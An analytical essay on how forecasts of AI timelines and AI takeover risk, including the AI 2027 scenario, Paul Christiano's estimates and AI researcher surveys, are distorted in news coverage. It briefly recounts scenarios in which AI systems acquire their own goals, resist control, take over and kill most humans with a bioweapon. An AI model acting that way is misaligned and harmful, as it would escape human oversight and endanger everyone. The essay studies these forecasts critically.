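*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publishing on 3 April 2025.

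In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all of its coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. OpenBrain's AI systems then do more and more of the research needed to build their successors, and within about a year they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The company notices signs that the systems have goals of their own. The story has two endings. In one, the company continues at full speed, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down a little and switches to a safer design, which works.

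The authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland said in a podcast interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they wrote the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. He also said that a detailed forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people something definite to argue with. The team chose goals that it thought the AI systems had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of adopting, because any specific choice would have been improbable.

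Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as people, had been 2027 since late 2022 and was still 2027 in early 2024, when Lifland wrote the first draft. Lifland's own median was then 2038, eleven years after the events he was describing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The title year had started as the lead author's median but was now only close to the team's most likely year. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

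The table gives both men's medians for AGI, from the history that the AI Futures Project later published.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, work on the first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026, reports of a "delay" | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two versions of the group's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone that comes before AGI. Lifland's own median for that milestone was later, 2030, because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or left out something important. A reader could therefore have found four different medians for the two milestones (2027, 2028, 2030 and 2031) in one team's work from a single month, in addition to the 2027 that was a mode.

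As first published, AI 2027 warned that its story was one of many possible futures and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But its authors added a plain statement that 2027 was their most likely year, with medians "somewhat longer", only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

Anyone who saw only the title saw a year without any of these warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the title of a different work, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the grounds that titles are too short for probabilities. In *AI #117*, he recounts that a critic asked whether the book's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky really meant a probability of 100%, and that Yudkowsky thought the question absurd. This defence is weaker for a date, because "AI 2028" would have been just as short and would have matched Kokotajlo's median.

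Six weeks after publication, the New York Times ran an interview with Kokotajlo by the columnist Ross Douthat. A copy of Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, has the newspaper's heading, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The heading used 2027, the most likely year for a milestone in AI research, as the forecast date for machines taking over. In the story, the takeover happens over the following years.

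### The "delay" of January 2026

Kokotajlo wrote on X in November 2025 that his expectations had changed: "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He added that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The news coverage came about two months later, after the group had released a new forecasting model with an interactive website.

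The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is much better than its headline suggests. It says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the forecasters had longer timelines, and it quotes Kokotajlo's post. It contrasts 2027 with the "early 2030s" now forecast for AI that can code autonomously, and gives 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It also says that the new forecast gives no date for the destruction of humanity, the event in the headline.

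Other outlets were less accurate. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", followed by a note that he was changing his timeline, but even in the race ending, the AI doesn't kill people until 2030. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the scenario as predicting humanity's destruction, and its opening doesn't mention the other ending. "Deadline" is also the wrong word for a median, which leaves an even chance that the event comes later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* made a subtler mistake. It reported Kokotajlo as adding that 2027 had been only a "central estimate" at publication. That term naturally suggests a median, but his median was 2028 at the time.

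The AI Futures Project answered with a post that named the outlets and their errors:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of reaching an AI milestone in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model, which the website calculated by setting every input to its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
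- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror treated the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's view. The defaults were Lifland's median inputs, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

If the Guardian ran the same text as the Irish Examiner, the complaint about confidence is a little harsh, because the caveat was there. The complaint about comparing different statistics is sound. A reader who compared the 2027 in the title with the new 2034 would have seen a delay of seven years. But if a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does by the group's own convention, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo's most likely year moved even less, by one year, to 2028 in the early 2026 forecast that Toby Ord examined.

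Most of that change had also happened before January. Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2029 in August 2025 and 2030 in November. Lifland's estimate had reached 2035 by November and then stayed there. The new website prompted news stories, but the forecasters had revised their estimates over the previous nine months, mostly in posts that few journalists covered.

The group accepted part of the blame. It wrote that comparing the old mode with the new model's date was wrong, "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very ...". The group had labelled the website's default forecast as Lifland's in the explanation at the top left, but afterwards it changed the default to Kokotajlo's. It is not surprising that four newspapers made the same mistake, because a fair comparison in early January required two medians from April 2025 that weren't prominent. Journalists also had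 to know that the displayed date was neither a median forecast nor Kokotajlo's.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also announced a postponement, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He describes the scenario as one in which AGI arrives in 2027 "and in short order kills us all", and writes that Kokotajlo now agrees with him that AGI probably won't arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, so he thought there was roughly an even chance that it would.

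Marcus had made a better objection earlier, when he allowed that the scenario was conceivable but said the future was vastly more likely to go differently. Lifland would agree about the details, many of which he calls individually unlikely. But the objection applies to any story told month by month, and it has little bearing on whether 2027 was a reasonable year to choose.

### What officials said about it

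Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read the scenario. Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, is an interview with Vance released on 21 May 2025, six days after Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance told Douthat, adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He named neither the paper nor its author, but Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had the gist, which leaves little doubt that Vance meant the scenario.

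Vance did not mention 2027 or give a probability in the part of the interview about AI that Mowshowitz reproduces at length. His stated worries about AI included chatbots displacing human relationships, the collapse of cybersecurity and interference with communications in space. On jobs he expected "a relatively slow pace of change", which is hard to reconcile with a scenario where AI overtakes every human expert within three years.

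Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused and China did not. The second half of *AI 2027* centers on this problem of a race with China that makes a pause difficult. Vance may have taken the argument from the scenario or already believed it, but he discussed the race and not the date.

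Marcus goes much further, writing that the country has built its "entire national policy" around the idea of imminent AGI. Marcus also writes that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods" when he learned that Kokotajlo's timeline had lengthened. Marcus is a committed critic of the scenario, so his description is better evidence that Krishnan noticed the revision than of exactly what he objected to. If Krishnan did feel misled about the date, the title and the missing medians would help explain why, because Kokotajlo's median had not been as early as 2027 at any point since publication.

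Other remarks by officials fit poorly with the claim that a forecast of AGI by 2027 was driving policy. Three months before the Douthat interview, at a summit in Paris, Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a belief then common among Trump officials that people were greatly overstating what AI could do. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In August 2025 he set out his own vision of AI in a post on X. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presents that post as a case for believing that humans are still in control.

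Sacks was arguing against a whole school of thought, and *AI 2027* was only one product of it. The administration later began to reconsider because of a new frontier model, according to Platformer. Officials had been unmoved by a forecast of what AI would be able to do, but they responded once a company had built a model that could do it.

### 2027 again

While newspapers were reporting a delay, Lifland and Kokotajlo were checking their scenario against events. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they thought 75% was closer. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, which they expected to push the dates back. Still,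 a scenario running at two thirds of its predicted speed is late by a year or two, and "postponed" suggests a longer delay.

The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding more than a year earlier, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. The change in August was slight, though *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group as "somewhat more confident" because its evidence had improved. A much larger revision followed less than three months later, on 10 November.

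The cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. After 11 weeks of looking at internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI doing some of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly the original pace plus 80% of the extra 0.9. That speed-up would be five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. In August, even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

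Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been December 2030.

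The 2027 date depends on several assumptions beyond METR's measurements. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, the AI-driven acceleration could be about 1.2 to 2.6 times. The authors' simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and one version of their full model gave a median of February 2027. They wrote that they were publishing quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

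The forecast's condition that there be no slowdown deserves more attention than it got, because the forecasters hope it won't be met. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments took that advice, a superhuman AI researcher might not arrive in 2027, and the forecast would not have been wrong. Reports that leave out the condition present a policy warning as a prediction that no policy can affect.

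The title, which continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the condition. It appears only in brackets in the third paragraph. The April 2025 title had given a year without saying that it was the most likely one. In November 2026 the year had a much higher estimated probability, but the title again left out a qualification.

John Croxton's article *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) appeared nine days later on the defence news site Defense One and also ran in its sister publication, Nextgov/FCW. Its headline claim is that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and its summary line mentions a possible runaway loop in research. Neither includes the condition. "May" and "as soon as" are honest hedges that suit the 35–65% estimate well. But the authors' firmest claim was about an AI that works as a researcher, and the headline doesn't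 show that they treat this as a separate milestone that comes before AI that beats experts at everything.

A Chinese report on the Phoenix media group's news site, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), handled the condition better. Its headline says that a super AI researcher might arrive next year and omits the condition, but the text includes it in the same sentence as the forecast. The article also warns that METR's 80% was a subjective guess, and gives the uncertainty around the 1.9, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8 under METR's main method and from 1.1 to 2.9 across other assumptions. But its summary line says that the forecast for a super AI researcher had moved forward by five months. Five months was how far the current acceleration was ahead of the one in the 2025 story, while Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by a year or more.

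Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the most careful distinctions. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. He lists six things that an AI timeline can measure, from the first system with a given ability to the death of every human. He also writes that timelines become longer if companies or governments act together to limit the pace. He was writing for specialists, and at greater length than a newspaper would allow.

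### "A high risk" within three years

On 9 November 2026, the day before the update, Paul Christiano opened a series of three lectures in Toronto by saying he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His several older estimates of disaster include a 22% chance of a takeover, but this time he gave no numerical probability. He did give a definite period, which many statements of p(doom) lack.

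According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano explained shortly afterwards that he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and nobody, including a president, could stop them. He said it was hard to put a figure on "high", but that if development continued as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, making the true risk lower, but thought it would still be exceptionally high.

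Newspapers and websites separated the number from its condition in different ways. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, kept the three years in both headline and text and quoted Christiano's view that there were meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months. It left out both the coin flip and the condition. Readers had to decide for themselves what "high" meant, and for such a risk some would say 5% and others 80%. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Newsweek's report on the later lectures, led with how an AI system might resist control. A headline about a mechanism has no number to distort, but readers can't learn from it how likely or how near Christiano thinks the danger is.

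Wells reported the coin flip and its condition in full, but the line under his title is "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said". Christiano's nearest remark was that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. The most likely cause can still have a probability below half. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in many countries, yet most people there die of something else. Christiano also thought it only "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. Wells reported the most likely cause of death as a probable one, which is the same mistake that headlines about *AI 2027* made with the most likely year.

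A week later Christiano gave a figure for a shorter period. In a podcast interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the world was facing "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The technology site The Next Web ran the story under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The article quotes his exact words, which look less precise. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, much as Martin Hellman did for nuclear war. On a logarithmic scale, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

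The headline also changed "over the next year" to "next year", which most people would take to mean 2027. His board seat made the estimate seem more official, although he had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin's introduction makes clear.

The one-year and three-year figures are easy to combine wrongly because they apply to different policies as well as different periods. A constant risk of 10% a year would give a 27% chance over three years, about half of the 50% given for that period. For the total to reach 50% after a 10% first year, the second and third years would each need a risk of about 25%. Christiano did say that much of the risk was further out. But the 50% figure assumed development at full speed, and he told Patel that if developers raced ahead without precautions, the risk over the next year would be "significantly more than" 10%.

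Patel's own headline was "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". It referred to another estimate, a one in three chance of superintelligence that powerful within a year. Patel gave the probability in the summary below, along with the condition "absent any slowing down". Christiano's estimate of the risk of a takeover was lower because he thinks AI that could overthrow a government might not do so, and a reader who confused the two estimates would triple that risk.

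*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), from the small business site EconoTimes, gives the person, period, event, number and a condition in its headline. It goes on to specify the condition as a failure "to take proactive steps". This is vaguer than the condition Wells reported, since a lab could take some proactive steps and still develop AI at nearly full speed. Even so, someone who read only the headline would know that the 50% depends on what companies do.

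## Expert surveys: how the wording of the question drops out of the number

Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo chose which events to forecast and could explain afterwards what they had meant. Survey respondents supply only a number. Whoever writes the survey decides which event the question covers, over what period and under what conditions, and a reader who sees only the number has to guess all three.

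### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 of them took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025.

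Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The response rate was 15%, which she considers typical or high for a survey of this kind. The team offered payment, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress".

Most questions went to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. This let the team ask more questions and also test how wording affected the answers. When random groups see different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

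The 2023 figures are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026).

More recent forecasts come from other groups, which ask different questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, said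 2028, and the public said 2037. These dates can't be used to update the AI Impacts figures, because AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller random group was asked about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

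| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| Told to ignore adoption | Yes | Yes |
| Told to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Asked about particular occupations beforehand | No | Yes |
| 10% date, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% date, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% date, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

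An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On that reading, the forecast date for occupations can't be later than the one for tasks, yet it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years later in both previous surveys. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know why it exists.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), points out two differences between the questions about tasks and occupations. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The other group, before giving a date for all occupations, had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking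 about the hardest job may well have led them to give a later date. The preprint adds that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The form of the answer also mattered. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of the milestone arriving would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate and gave the two equal weight, so 2047 partly reflects that decision.

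The 13-year change since the 2022 survey was smaller than the 17-year difference between two ways of asking the same question. But it was a real change in opinion, because the team used the same wording and the same mix of formats both times. Even the format that produced the longer wait in 2023 gave a shorter one than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The team fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, which is not the date a typical researcher gave. Suppose three researchers put the chance that the milestone arrives by a certain year at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, although two of the three think the milestone will probably come later. It would therefore be a mistake to report that "half of researchers expect" the milestone by 2047.

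### Which date the reports used

The survey team gave the later date alongside the earlier one in the paper's abstract, and AI Impacts wrote in its announcement that the two questions had received "very different answers", as they always had.

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* used the forecast for tasks in its headline and rounded the wait to 20 years, though the forecast year, 2047, was 24 years after the survey. The article kept the condition that science continues undisrupted. Someone who read only the headline would not know that the forecast wait was 93 years when the question was about occupations.

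*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, gives both dates but explains the gap by saying that the occupations estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey question explicitly excluded deployment. Some respondents may have included it anyway, as the preprint suggests, but the report presents this possible misreading as the definition. An official who relied on the report could wrongly conclude that researchers expect capable machines in 2047 and then almost 70 years of gradual adoption, which would leave plenty of time to prepare.

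Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, criticises showing the tasks result by itself and combines the two questions. There is a good case for combining them, because if both describe nearly the same event, the survey gives no reason to prefer one date, and the gap suggests that researchers' views on the timing are unsettled. A reporter with room for one sentence could give the range from 2047 to 2116.

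### Four questions about extinction

The team also asked about extinction in several ways. Nearly every respondent answered the question in the top row of the table and one of the other three.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
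| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Extinction through losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the general one. Part of the reason is that people favour round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% on the general question and 51% on the narrower one, and this small rise past the halfway mark was enough to double the median.

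The median also does not show how much the respondents disagreed. On the general question the mean was 16.2%, and Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. From this one question, a newspaper could have reported a risk of 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

The survey is also the source of the popular claim about what "half of AI researchers" believe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more, which is what a median of 5% means. The more alarming version, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, fits only the question about control. That question also had a median of 10% in 2022, but only 162 people answered it. On the top question in the table, the share giving at least 10% was close to half in 2022, at 48%, but fell to 38% a year later.

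Even where the 10% is right, the short version leaves out most of the question. The respondents were the 15% of invited researchers who took part. They gave a probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' reply to critics that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary if many respondents had those outcomes in mind.

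Language models now give similar figures. Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore get a survey figure without the survey's question or the range of answers.

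Surveys that differ in both question and respondents can produce very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people at a Harvard event, before they had heard the speakers. The organisers adapted the AI Impacts question, adding "unimpeded" in brackets and offering ranges to choose from. The respondents had also chosen to attend an event on the subject. Nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap between this median and the AI Impacts figure of 5%.

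A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which had a 4% response rate, seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not". One of its questions was about the single thing that worried researchers most. A researcher could name misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

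Reporters can avoid some of this confusion by printing the questions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the questions from five national polls, in which the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Readers could compare the wordings before deciding whether opinion had really varied by 22 points.

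### The criticism and the reply

Several AI researchers told Scientific American that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, and he thought almost any answer to those could support alarming conclusions. His objection is fair for the question in the top row of the table, but the three direct questions about extinction made no such assumption, and the answers to them were at least as high.

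Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the AI could do, or when. The control question does name a mechanism in outline, and it produced the highest median of the four questions. A more detailed scenario might have produced a lower number, but we can't tell from this survey.

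Other objections concerned who answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had left out AI ethics conferences and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that junior and senior researchers gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes. Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the existential risks of AI. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

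The magazine claimed more in its headline than its evidence supported. In the line below, it wrote that the survey "may have been biased", and none of the critics offered a better estimate to show that the survey had exaggerated the risk.

Grace replied at greater length in the AI Impacts document of October 2025. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question with the 100-year limit, because the team had randomly assigned the others to a different version. Some critics had wrongly concluded that most people skipped the subject. About 97% of respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, and 95% answered one of the three about extinction.

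She also argues that the versions support one another. People who put the chance at 5% or more within 100 years should put it at least that high with no time limit, and people who give at least 5% to a loss of control should give at least that much to all causes together. This reasoning is sound for a minimum, and no version had a median below 5%. It gives much less support to any exact figure, because the narrower question had a higher median than the general question that includes it.

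The people who didn't reply are a bigger problem. Grace calculates that if the 5% of participants who dropped out and the 5% who skipped a question had all been the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%. A similar calculation can't cover the 85% who never took part, since their answers could in principle have moved the median anywhere. Her best evidence is that people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners keen to be heard can't be responsible for the result.

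The same evidence supports Dietterich's remaining objection. He doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and people who can barely remember thinking about the subject certainly haven't. Grace doesn't claim that they have. She regards the forecasts as rough estimates that disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Whether such estimates should guide policy is a separate dispute. Both of them treat the 5% as a fact about researchers' opinions, but the headlines of January 2024 presented it as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

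### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they first saw examples of rare events and then completed the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

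The Institute changed the question in two ways at once, by adding examples of probabilities and by asking for answers in a "1 in X" format instead of percentages. One of the examples was the chance of being killed by lightning, which it gave as 1 in 300,000. This may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or it may have suggested a suitable size for the answer. The median answer made extinction 50 times less likely than death by lightning. Without a group that saw the examples and answered in percentages, it is hard to tell whether the examples or the format had the larger effect on the answers.

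Grace doubts that AI researchers are affected nearly as much. According to AI Impacts, someone who believed in a chance of 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%". But the public sample did give 5% when asked for a percentage, perhaps because 5% is a conventional way to express "unlikely". Her other arguments are better. Many researchers gave much higher numbers, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny one, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't. She also knows of only one case where the effect was observed, and points out that the smaller answers are not necessarily more reliable.

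A forecasting tournament that the Institute ran in 2022 shows how much the choice of experts matters even when everyone forecasts the same event. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give these medians:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
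| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The tournament included 88 superforecasters, 15 general existential risk experts, and a combined 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk. Because the groups are small, the intervals are wide, and the 5% from the AI Impacts survey is well within the AI experts' interval. Even so, the highest median is more than 12 times the lowest. A journalist could write "experts put the risk at" before any of the four numbers. The tournament figures also exclude disempowerment, which the AI Impacts questions included.

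### A forecast of a vote, reported as a forecast of AI

In November 2025 the Institute itself left out part of a question when it reported the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented forecasts from experts whom the Institute surveys repeatedly. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI independently develops new cures for cancer, among other achievements. The Institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

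The Institute had instead asked the panelists what share of them would, when the time came, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Forecasts can then be scored against that vote when no measurement could show which scenario had occurred. But the expected share of votes for a scenario is not the probability that it will occur.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be plainly rapid, in which case 90% of the panel would vote for "rapid". Otherwise progress will be moderate, but 15% of the panel would still vote for "rapid" because people judge such things differently. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. This expert would have given the answer the Institute reported while believing that rapid progress had a 10% chance. The expected share matches the probability only in special cases, such as when the panel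 will be unanimous whatever happens. Panelists also had to pick the nearest of three descriptions, so they could vote for "rapid" even if AI had not cured cancer.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the error, and the Institute changed both the report and its forum post. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, welcomed the correction and quoted the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

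The mistake probably did little damage to the main news story. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the panel with the heads of AI companies, and Murphy and colleagues based that contrast on the vast majority of their forecasts, not just the three scenarios. "The average expert" simplifies a lot, though, since disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. The corrected sentence about the 23% is accurate, but few newspapers would print a forecast of how a panel will vote in 2030 without trying to turn it back into a probability.

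## How members of the public read the numbers

Newspaper readers have to interpret a number that somebody else chose, unlike survey respondents, who produce their own. For decades, psychologists have studied how people interpret such numbers, mostly using floods, car accidents, climate reports and official statistics. Estimates on those subjects can be checked against a record. Because no such record exists for nuclear war or the loss of control over AI, some findings apply much better than others to those risks.

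### The flood that is due

The return period is the figure most like "about 35 years" that psychologists have tested. Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran two experiments on how people read it, described in the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*. In the first, 243 college students each saw one of three pictures of flood levels on an imaginary creek in the American West. The levels were labelled with return periods in one picture, the percentage chance of a flood in another, and only the letters A, B and C in the third. Some students in each group read that a flood had reached the 10-year (or 10%, or "A") level the year before. The others read that the last such flood had come ten years ago. All the students then marked the likelihood of another flood soon on a line without numbers, and the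 researchers converted the marks into probabilities.

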